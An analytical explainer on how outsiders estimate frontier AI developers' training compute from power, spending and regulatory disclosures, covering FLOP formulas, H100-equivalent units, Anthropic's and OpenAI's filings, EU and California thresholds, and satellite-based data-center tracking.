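# Estimating Frontier Training Compute Between Annual Disclosures

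## What is being estimated, and why it has to be inferred

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication, and the largest models take more than 10^25 of them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, rarely publish this number. They publish figures in gigawatts or dollars instead, often months late, and outsiders have to estimate the number of operations from those.

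Suppose someone wants to know in early December 2026 how much compute OpenAI uses for training. The latest official total for the company's computing resources is from January. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, put them at 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), published in September, discussed the company's compute strategy but gave no newer total. Anthropic's October filing for a stock-market listing gives spending instead of power. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and the filing gives no gigawatt figures or breakdown by type of chip.

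Forecasters use estimates of undisclosed training compute to extrapolate how fast training compute will grow. Regulators need them because legal duties begin at 10^25 FLOP of training compute in the European Union and 10^26 in California.

### Four quantities that go by one name

"Compute" can mean any of these:

1. The FLOP of one final training run, meaning the run or runs that produce a released model. This includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The legal thresholds concern the training of a single model, so this is the quantity nearest to them.
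2. All R&D compute over a period, usually a year. On top of the final runs it takes in experiments, abandoned runs and the generation of synthetic training data.
3. Total compute over a period, which is R&D compute plus whatever goes into serving users. Running a trained model, for customers or inside the company, is called inference.
4. Chip capacity at a date: how many chips a developer has at its disposal, and how fast they could run.

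Confusing a developer's total compute with the compute used for its final training runs leads to large mistakes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, publishes the most detailed public estimates of how much compute developers have. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, and adds that in 2024 most of the R&D compute went to research and experiments. If both proportions held in the same year, final training runs would account for less than a quarter of the total.

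Chip capacity is also a different kind of quantity from the other three. It is a stock, like the number of taxis in a city, whereas operations over a year are a flow, like the miles those taxis drive. When a fleet grows fast, the difference matters a lot. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If the fleet grew at a steady exponential rate in between, its average over 2025 was

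$$\frac{1.74 - 0.386}{\ln(1.74/0.386)} \approx 0.9 \text{ million.}$$

This figure is illustrative, not published, but the problem it shows is general. Multiplying the December fleet by twelve months gives nearly twice the chip-time OpenAI had.

Spending has the same problem, because at a company that is growing quickly, the December run rate (the annualized level of spending at that moment) can be far above the year's total. Capacity under contract also should not be counted as capacity in use. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) measures progress against a goal of "securing" 10 gigawatts, which mostly means signing agreements for future capacity.

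### Two ways to count operations

Researchers have long estimated training compute from either a model's architecture or the hardware used to train it. The European Commission (2025) sets out both approaches in an annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models.

The architecture-based formula is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens (word fragments). Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the six. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model processes a token, so the forward pass costs two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs twice that. Two plus four is six. Thus *UberWeb* (2026) puts Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training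 tokens, at 6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Some models, called mixtures of experts, switch on only part of the network for each token, and for those $N$ covers the active parameters alone.

The factor of six is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a typical range of 5 to 8. One reason for the spread is attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, because its computation per token grows with the length of the text. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts 57.9 billion operations per token for a model with 8.03 billion parameters and sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 7.2 operations per parameter. Attention makes up 22% of that total. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts attention's share at about 2% for a run that limited attention to one document at a time. An error of a fifth is tolerable here because other steps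 in the estimate introduce larger errors.

The formula also applies only when the model is trained on every token it processes. When a model only generates text, for example to produce synthetic data, there is no backward pass, so each token takes closer to two operations per parameter.

The hardware-based formula starts from the machines:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{seconds.}$$

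In a small case in *Thomson* (2026), eight Nvidia B200 chips, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, ran for 900 seconds at an assumed 30% utilization. The estimated compute is 8 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 900 = 4.86 × 10^18 FLOP.

Utilization, or MFU (model FLOP utilization), is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs, but some reported values fall well outside that range. The Beam run reached 21% in steady operation, and slow restarts lowered its average to 18%. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 21% for the main pretraining phase and 8% for a later one. Thomson's developers measured 85% in one long-sequence stage. For their larger model, they used stage-by-stage measurements from the smaller one, and the resulting estimate was 2.2 times what a flat 30%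 would have given. None of these is a frontier run, and it's unclear how well their figures apply to one.

The two formulas are mostly not independent checks on each other, because MFU is itself calculated from $6N$. Engineers multiply the tokens a run processes per second by roughly $6N$, then divide by the combined peak speed of the chips. Putting a run's own average MFU into the hardware formula therefore cancels the chip count, peak speed and training time, leaving $6ND$. The hardware formula adds information only when the utilization comes from another source, as it usually must for frontier developers, because they keep parameter and token counts secret. For OpenAI's GPT-4, Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, and it grades the result "speculative", which means a 90% interval of a factor of 31 in either direction.

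### Units for chips and power

Developers use many kinds of chip, so measuring a fleet requires a common unit. A fleet's size in H100-equivalents (H100e) is its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second. Eight-bit arithmetic stores each number in eight bits, which is less precise but faster than using more bits. In an example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

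H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data to and from memory about 40% faster, according to the specifications in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). An H200 still counts as one H100e, even for work where memory is the bottleneck.

Confusing number formats can cause a worse error. Researchers commonly quote utilization against a chip's 16-bit peak, which for the H100 is 989 trillion operations a second, but H100e is defined by the 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion. A run at 40% of the 16-bit peak is therefore at 20% of the 8-bit peak, so multiplying an H100e count by 1,979 trillion and then by 40% gives twice the correct throughput. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* notes that the speed of a 4-bit run can exceed 100% of the 16-bit peak.

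Power figures are also ambiguous. They can refer to IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or to total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. The ratio of total facility power to IT power is called PUE (power usage effectiveness). A 100-megawatt facility with a PUE of 1.25 has 80 megawatts for computing. Friar did not specify which kind of power OpenAI's gigawatt figures refer to, but Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they refer to IT power. If they refer to total facility power, the IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

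### From megawatts or dollars to training operations

With these units, we can convert OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into an estimate of training compute. The chip count in the first row below and the R&D share of roughly half come from Epoch AI. The other figures are illustrative round numbers.

| Step | Conversion | Result for OpenAI, 2025 | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to chips | About 900 H100e per megawatt | 1.74 million H100e at year-end | Mix of chips; IT or facility power |
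| Chips to chip-hours | Average fleet of 0.9 million × 8,760 hours | 7.9 billion H100e-hours | Timing of growth; idle chips |
| Chip-hours to FLOP | 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 40% | 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP | Utilization; number format |
| All compute to R&D | About one half | 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP | What the company books as R&D |
| R&D to final training runs | Less than half, if 2024's pattern held | Under 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP | Almost no public data |

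(The 40% is a figure for training, and inference may run at a very different rate. The inference half drops out in the fourth row, so this does little harm to the final result.)

An estimator can also convert spending directly into chip-hours by dividing a year's cloud bill by the price of a chip-hour, which avoids having to guess the average fleet size. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. At $2 per H100e-hour, that buys 8.2 billion hours, close to the 7.9 billion in the table. At $1.50 it buys 10.9 billion, so the agreement depends on the assumed price. To estimate the number of chips at a given date, an estimator divides annualized cloud spending at that date by the cost of renting one chip for a year.

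Because the links multiply, their errors add on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the spread of the product follows from

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of one conversion factor. Take four links, each uncertain by a factor of 1.3 either way. The product is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7, and not by the 2.9 that results if every link errs in the same direction. Real links aren't fully independent, so the truth probably lies somewhere between. For comparison, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the chip count alone runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, and that is only the first link.

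### Anchors, proxies and nowcasts

The resulting estimate is for the end of 2025. By December 2026 it is almost a year out of date, and OpenAI's reported power capacity had been tripling every year.

Economists face a similar delay with gross domestic product. In the United States, GDP is a quarterly figure, and the first estimate arrives nearly a month after the quarter ends. In the meantime, economists use monthly releases on employment, construction and retail sales to estimate current GDP, a practice called nowcasting. *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting* (Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas, 2020) describes the traditional method, which treats the less frequent series as a hidden quantity that more frequent data measure with noise. Statisticians call this a state-space model, and they typically use the Kalman filter to update its estimate as each new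 number comes in. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has run a nowcast of this kind on 36 data series.

In a nowcast, the anchor is the infrequent official figure, and the proxies are imperfectly related series that are updated more often. For a developer's compute, the anchors are disclosures like Friar's three power figures. Candidate proxies include the power capacity of the data centers the developer uses, its cloud spending and the sales of the companies that make its chips. The nowcast uses the proxies to update the estimate from the last anchor, and is corrected when the next anchor is published.

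The analogy is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, GDP nowcasters can use close to 300 quarters of postwar data to learn how employment or retail sales relate to output, while OpenAI has published only three annual figures. Second, the official GDP figure reports GDP itself, but a developer's anchor is in gigawatts or dollars, so getting from it to training compute still requires every conversion in the table above.

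Perhaps for these reasons, no published estimate of a developer's compute appears to use a state-space model that mixes annual and monthly data. Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo calculations, in which it draws each uncertain input at random many times and reports the spread of the results. Each estimate describes a developer's fleet at the end of a year.

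## What developers and their suppliers officially disclose, and when

To use an official figure as an anchor, an estimator has to know what kind of measurement it is. Write $x(t)$ for a developer's chip capacity at time $t$, in H100e. A year's compute bill is then roughly

$$\int_{\text{year}} p(t)\,x(t)\,dt,$$

where $p(t)$ is the price of one H100e for a year. A figure in megawatts is closer to $x(T)/k$, where $T$ is a single date and $k$ is the number of H100e per megawatt. So dollars give a sum over a period, blurred by prices, and megawatts give a level at one moment, blurred by the mix of chips. A legal threshold gives much less. It tells outsiders at most that the FLOP behind one model exceeded some number.

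### Anthropic's S-1

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public files a Form S-1, a prospectus that includes its accounts. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public almost five months later, on October 26. Its newest compute figures covered the first half of the year, which had ended 118 days earlier.

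That version also had blanks, and Tom's Hardware listed third-quarter revenue and the total of all commitments among them. Anthropic supplied both on November 2 in an amended S-1, which The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) summarizes. The amendment brought the accounts up to September 30, only 33 days before it was filed.

The main compute figure is an expense called "compute and infrastructure". It came to $18.808 billion for January to September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Subtracting the first-half figure of $8.945 billion, reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), gives about $9.86 billion for the third quarter.

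The same subtraction works for 2025. The nine-month expense rose by $14.4 billion in a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so the expense for the first nine months of 2025 was about $4.4 billion. The blogger Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of $7.3 billion for all of 2025, which leaves about $2.9 billion for the fourth quarter. Because the totals are rounded, the fourth-quarter figure could be anywhere from $2.8 billion to $3.0 billion. Epoch AI's Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, gives a figure of $433 million for 2023. If that figure also comes from the S-1, outsiders waited almost three years for it.

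These dollars pay for capacity, and Anthropic records the expense "as compute becomes available to us", according to the filing as quoted by Tom's Hardware. An idle chip therefore costs as much as a busy one. This makes the spending useful for estimating $x(t)$, since the bill follows the capacity Anthropic has and doesn't move with customer demand from week to week. It is less useful for estimating operations performed, because the accounts don't report utilization.

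Anthropic also manages all its compute as "a single, shared resource," as quoted by Tom's Hardware, and does not disclose how it divides that compute between R&D and customers. But outsiders can work out a rough division from the published accounts, which spread the cost over several expense lines. Anthropic names its types of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs) without giving shares, so $p(t)$ is an average over a hardware mix that outsiders don't know.

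That average can change with the mix of contracts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) also reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5 billion of capacity bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multiyear deals. That capacity made up about half the quarter's compute bill. If short-term chips cost, hypothetically, 50% more per hour, an estimator who applied the long-term price to the whole bill would overstate capacity by about a fifth.

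### Commitments are not capacity

The amended S-1 also discloses about $895.4 billion in signed purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. This is the largest number in the filing but one of the least useful for a nowcast. CNN Chile reports that only half, about $447.5 billion, falls before the end of 2030, and IBTimes UK reports that the rest runs to 2045.

Earlier estimates of the same total varied widely. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters used a confidential draft in September to put expected spending at $518 billion or more, and MarketWatch put it at as much as $807 billion in October. Some of the gap comes from new contracts, and the rest from adding up different kinds of figures, since the contract list in Tom's Hardware mixes guaranteed minimums with upper limits and estimates.

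The part due within twelve months of September 30, $69.8 billion, is more informative. Third-quarter compute expense annualizes to about $39 billion. Payments due aren't the same as expenses, and the comparison could mislead in either direction. For example, Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027, so a total of firm commitments may leave out much of what Anthropic will spend under it.

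Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, which should make its disclosures regular. The company classes itself as a "non-accelerated filer" on the cover of its S-1, and SEC rules ordinarily give such companies 90 days after year-end to file an annual report. A full-year compute figure for 2026 should arrive by the end of March 2027. If Anthropic then reports every quarter, as listed American companies customarily do, outsiders will have a quarterly dollar figure to base estimates on, for a frontier developer that had no such figure until this autumn.

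### What two Chinese developers reported

Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses report R&D compute and inference spending separately, a breakdown that Anthropic withholds. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* lists the figures with page references. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of that year. Both companies are small by frontier standards. Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter of 2026 is more than fifty times MiniMax's for three quarters of 2025.

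A prospectus is a one-time disclosure, though, and later reports can be less detailed. The management discussion in Zhipu AI's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* attributes higher R&D expenses to staff costs and computing fees, without dividing the total between them. R&D expenses grew 45% in 2025, to RMB3,180 million. Zhipu AI had already reported RMB1,595 million for the first half in its draft prospectus, so the second half came to RMB1,586 million. Growth therefore stopped in the middle of the year, which a smooth curve through the annual totals would not show.

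Computing fees may even have fallen. Share-based pay across the whole company rose from RMB159 million in the first half to RMB399 million in the second, and part of that increase was presumably counted as R&D, leaving less of the R&D total for everything else. R&D spending then grew again, and in the first half of 2026 it was 36.6% higher than a year earlier, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). Z.ai published that figure two months after the period ended.

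Capital expenditure can stop tracking a developer's spending on computing when the developer changes how it obtains that computing. Z.ai's capital expenditure fell 84% in 2025, from RMB462 million to RMB75 million, while its computing fees rose. In 2024 it had mainly leased computing equipment and counted the leases as capital expenditure. In 2025 it mainly bought computing as a service, which counts as an operating cost. At Anthropic, leasing could move costs the other way, out of compute expense. Anthropic has signed about $161 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, excluding interest. If it books part of the cost of those chips as interest, its compute expense will understate what it pays for them.

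### Suppliers, landlords and parent companies

A supplier's filings sometimes contain information that its customer doesn't disclose. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter, reports that TeraWulf, a data center company, recorded a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts to Anthropic in a July filing. TeraWulf will deliver that capacity in 2027 and 2028, so the lease doesn't show how much Anthropic has today. The newsletter also describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Readers can piece together the vehicle's $35 billion of debt only from four other companies' filings. Supplier filings also omit some deals. A CoreWeave deal that journalists put at $6.8 billion appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of the company's SEC filings.

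SpaceX develops AI through SpaceXAI and also rents computing capacity to other developers. It went public in June 2026, and InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, citing SpaceX's S-1, puts its contract with Anthropic at up to $45 billion through May 2029. In Anthropic's October filing, the figure for SpaceXAI is up to $120.5 billion, also into 2029. The two companies presumably enlarged the deal between the two filings. Estimators need to record the date of a contract figure along with its size. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, so anyone who attributes every chip SpaceX owns to SpaceXAI will count some chips twice when adding up compute across developers.

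SpaceX now reports results as a public company. On October 20, less than three weeks after the end of September, it announced its first profit since listing (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*). Large cloud and chip companies also report quarterly, generally within two months of the quarter's end. Epoch AI builds its database of AI chip sales largely from such reports and last updated it on November 24 (Epoch AI, *The finances of AI*).

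The aggregate numbers are published on time and are not very surprising. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a first-quarter total of $156.1 billion for what appears to be the capital spending of the largest technology companies, compared with Epoch's February projection of $155.1 billion. Attributing this spending to individual labs is difficult because Google and Meta report capital spending for the whole company, and neither tells investors how much of the hardware goes to Google DeepMind or Meta Superintelligence Labs.

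The effect is visible in Epoch AI's 90% intervals for each developer's capacity at the end of 2025. Dividing the top of each interval by the bottom gives a simple measure of ignorance:

| Developer | Top of interval ÷ bottom | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 1.3 | Well-documented data centers |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | Its own power figures |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | Spending reports and data centers |
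| Google DeepMind | 2.5 | Parent company's total fleet |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.7 | Parent company's total fleet |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* attributes this to how much is known about the company's Colossus sites. Outsiders can study the few large buildings there, which narrows the estimate more than a rounded company figure does. Theَ precision doesn't come from an official statement of total capacity.

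### OpenAI's voluntary figures

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed several years of capacity figures in terms of power. Friar published the figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 together in January 2026, when the 2025 figure was a few weeks old and the 2023 figure was two years old.

She also rounded them, which causes proportionally larger errors in the smaller numbers. The 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, or 25% either way. The 1.9 for 2025 is accurate to within 3%, if "about 1.9" means rounding to the nearest tenth. Growth in 2024 was threefold using the rounded figures, but could have been anything from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold. If every value in the rounding interval is equally likely, the standard deviation of the logarithm is about 0.15 for 2023 and 0.015 for 2025. A state-space model should therefore allow ten times as much proportional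 rounding error for 2023 as for 2025.

A potentially larger problem is the date. Friar attached each figure to a year, not to a day. Epoch AI reads them as year-end levels, which seems the natural reading for a fleet that is growing fast. But if they were annual averages, and capacity tripled each year at a steady rate, the year-end level would be

$$\frac{\ln 3}{1 - 1/3} \approx 1.65$$

times the published one, or about 3.1 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Resolving this would take one sentence from OpenAI.

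The only figure available for 2026 is a planned one. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending approximately $50 billion on compute this year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Like Anthropic's expense line, this is a dollar sum over a period, but the year isn't over and nobody has audited the number. It belongs in a model as a forecast with a wide margin until the actual figure comes out.

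That may take a while, because OpenAI has no schedule for publishing these numbers and can choose when to release them. If a company tends to publish after a year of strong growth and not after a weak one, a missing figure is weak evidence of slow growth. A standard model that treats missing figures as missing at random would not account for this. Three data points are too few to tell whether OpenAI follows this pattern.

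### Rules that count FLOP

Only regulators ask developers to report training compute in operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks providers to estimate the total before starting a large pre-training run. A provider can therefore notify the Commission before training starts, which is earlier than any other disclosure.

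The Act counts computation used to improve a model before release, and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. This covers more than the final training run, because it includes generating synthetic data, but much less than a year of R&D, because it is limited to one model and the earlier models it derives from.

Providers may use either the hardware-based or the architecture-based method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. Outsiders' estimates are less precise. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the chip capacity of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta extend more than 40% above the median, and chip capacity is only the first step toward a figure in FLOP. The Commission probably holds the best figures for frontier training compute outside the developers themselves.

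The compute figures that providers report to the European Commission are not made public. The AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets, and the list of systemic-risk models that the Commission must publish need not include compute figures. The list also can't reliably show which models crossed the compute threshold, because the Commission can designate smaller models on other grounds and a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The notification duty has applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives providers a stronger incentive to report accurately to the Commission, but it gives outside estimators no new data.

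California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, or have started a run they intend to take past that threshold. A developer can therefore fall under the law without having completed a run that large. Covered developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework, but neither document has to state the training compute.

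Statisticians call an observation of this type censored, meaning that the true value lies above a known point. For a frontier developer, that point is now very low. 10^25 FLOP is less than half a percent of 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP, the upper bound worked out earlier for OpenAI's final training runs in 2025. Adding up many such reports is of limited help because both laws count compute cumulatively. Five models built on one pre-training run could each exceed the threshold because of the same operations.

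President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training above 10^26 operations to the federal government, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making those reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. The proposed reports would also have been confidential, but they would have created a regular series tied to training operations instead of dollars or gigawatts.

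The table sets out the main sources by what a model could do with them.

| Source | Unit and type of measurement | Frequency | Delay | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's S-1 and amendment | Dollars, cumulative sum | Once; regular reports should follow | 118 days, then 33 | Yes |
| Z.ai and MiniMax prospectuses | Money, sum split by purpose | Once | About three to six months | Yes |
| Z.ai's regular results | Yuan, sum of all R&D | Half-yearly | Two to three months | Yes |
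| Cloud, chip and parent companies' reports | Dollars, sum over many users | Quarterly | Usually under two months | Yes, rarely by developer |
| Landlords' filings | Megawatts, future level | Irregular | Often years ahead of use | Patchily |
| OpenAI's power figures | Gigawatts, rounded level | Irregular | Weeks to two years | Yes |
| OpenAI's 2026 compute budget | Dollars, planned annual sum | Once | Ahead of year-end | Yes |
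| EU notifications | FLOP, estimate for one model | Per model | Two weeks; can precede training | No |
| California transparency reports | Threshold only, for one model | Per model | At or before release | Yes, without FLOP |

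## Estimating compute from electrical power

To turn OpenAI's power figures into H100e, an estimator divides the power among the types of chip in the fleet, works out how many chips of each type that power can run, and weights each chip by its speed:

$$\text{H100e} = \sum_i \frac{P_i}{1.14\,w_i} \times \frac{s_i}{1{,}979}$$

Here $P_i$ is the IT power that goes to chips of type $i$, $w_i$ is the server power per chip, and $s_i$ is the chip's peak 8-bit speed in trillions of operations a second. Server power per chip is well above the chip's own rating because it includes a share of the processors, memory and fans around it. A standard eight-GPU H100 server has a maximum rating of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU, of which the GPU itself accounts for 700. The factor of 1.14 is Epoch AI's allowance for computing equipment outside the AI servers, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference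 design for a GB200 system.

For the end of 2025, Epoch AI uses these values:

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 (Hopper) | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 754 |
| Google's TPU fleet | Varies | Varies | 1,009 |

An estimator who starts from a facility's total power capacity has to divide it first by what Epoch AI calls peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total power capacity to IT capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. Companies publish PUE as a yearly average (Google's was 1.09 in 2025), which understates peak overhead because cooling systems use the most power on hot days.

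### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

Outsiders don't know exactly which chips OpenAI uses. Epoch AI assumes that each year OpenAI adds chips in the same mix that Nvidia sold a little earlier, since OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips and keeps them for years. Under this assumption, OpenAI has about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwell chips by the end of 2025. Each Blackwell chip draws more power, so the two generations draw almost the same total power.

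One gigawatt split evenly between Hopper and Blackwell chips would run 344,000 H100s and 239,000 GB200s. The GB200s are equivalent to 605,000 H100s, so the total is 949,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or 949 per megawatt. With Hopper chips alone the total would be 688,000 H100e, and with Blackwell alone 1.21 million. OpenAI's average is somewhat lower than the even split, at roughly 890 H100e per megawatt, partly because the modelled fleet still includes older A100s.

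Epoch's model draws each uncertain input at random. The last column below gives a rough estimate, calculated from the published ranges, of the standard deviation that each input contributes to the logarithm of the result.

| Input | Median | 90% range | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the 1.9 GW | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW | 0.01 |
| IT or facility power | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 | 0.11 |
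| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 | 0.09 |
| Equipment outside the AI servers | ÷ 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 | 0.09 |
| Lag from chip sale to use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters | 0.10 |

Applying the first three inputs to 1,900 megawatts gives a median IT power of 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291. Applying the other two to that result gives 1.74 million H100e, with an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A longer lag lowers the estimate because it means OpenAI was still installing Hopper chips when Nvidia had moved on to selling Blackwell.

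The interval reaches further down than up, mostly because of the 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power. Epoch AI considers that unlikely because the industry usually quotes IT power, and because a facility reading would leave OpenAI with just over a million H100e, which seems too few. (Its separate estimate from cloud spending is 1.64 million.)

No single input dominates the uncertainty, so no one fact would make the estimate precise. If OpenAI confirmed that it meant IT power, the combined spread would fall only from about 0.19 to 0.16.

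The table doesn't reflect uncertainty about whether 1.9 gigawatts was a year-end level or an annual average. It's also unclear whether OpenAI counted the computers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably didn't count them, and that they could make up a fleet as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's mixed fleet

The starting figure for Anthropic is much less reliable. It comes from an OpenAI memo to its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, since it was telling investors about its own lead in compute. Epoch AI allows for error in both directions, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

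Nvidia's sales can't supply the chip mix here, because Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The Nvidia and TPU fleets are about equally efficient per megawatt, so Epoch puts them together at 977 H100e per megawatt. It gives Trainium2 about 52% of the power, with a range of 35% to 70%. The blend is

$$0.52 \times 754 + 0.48 \times 977 \approx 861$$

Epoch's full simulation gives 865 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying this by the median power of 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

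The chip mix has little effect on the compute estimate. Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers it by only 15%. The published ranges imply that about four-fifths of the variance comes from the power figure, so a more accurate figure for Anthropic's power would improve the estimate far more than a list of its chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, worth 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic is presumably its main or only user. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, may add 200,000. The model's Trainium portion is about 540,000 H100e, which is consistent with these estimates, but Epoch chose the 52% share by looking at Rainier, so the agreement is weak support for the model. Rainier does show that Anthropic had at least several hundred thousand H100e before counting any Nvidia chips or TPUs. Reported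 cloud spending suggests a lower total than the model does, since Anthropic's 2025 bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo put its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's.

### Watching capacity between disclosures

Data centers are hard to hide because they need rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building, backup generators, and usually a substation. Epoch AI tracks large AI sites through satellite images, local permits, and company statements. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built, but counting the fans on the cooling units requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better.

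The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Epoch fitted a regression to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, relating a unit's capacity to features like the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

and multiplies by peak PUE to get facility power. The cooling overhead is there because power supplies and lighting also give off heat that the units have to remove.

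Analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each at one Google building in Omaha, from which the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

That was one of only two cases in which Epoch found a true cooling capacity for comparison, and the model was nearly perfect in both. Where Epoch had some other reference value, such as an estimate from a known number of chips, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of the reference. These figures overstate the method's accuracy a bit, because Epoch tuned the model partly on the same reference data, and the largest error was bigger before the tuning. Epoch's additional analysis more cautiously suggests that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The product specifications alone would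 allow errors of up to a factor of two.

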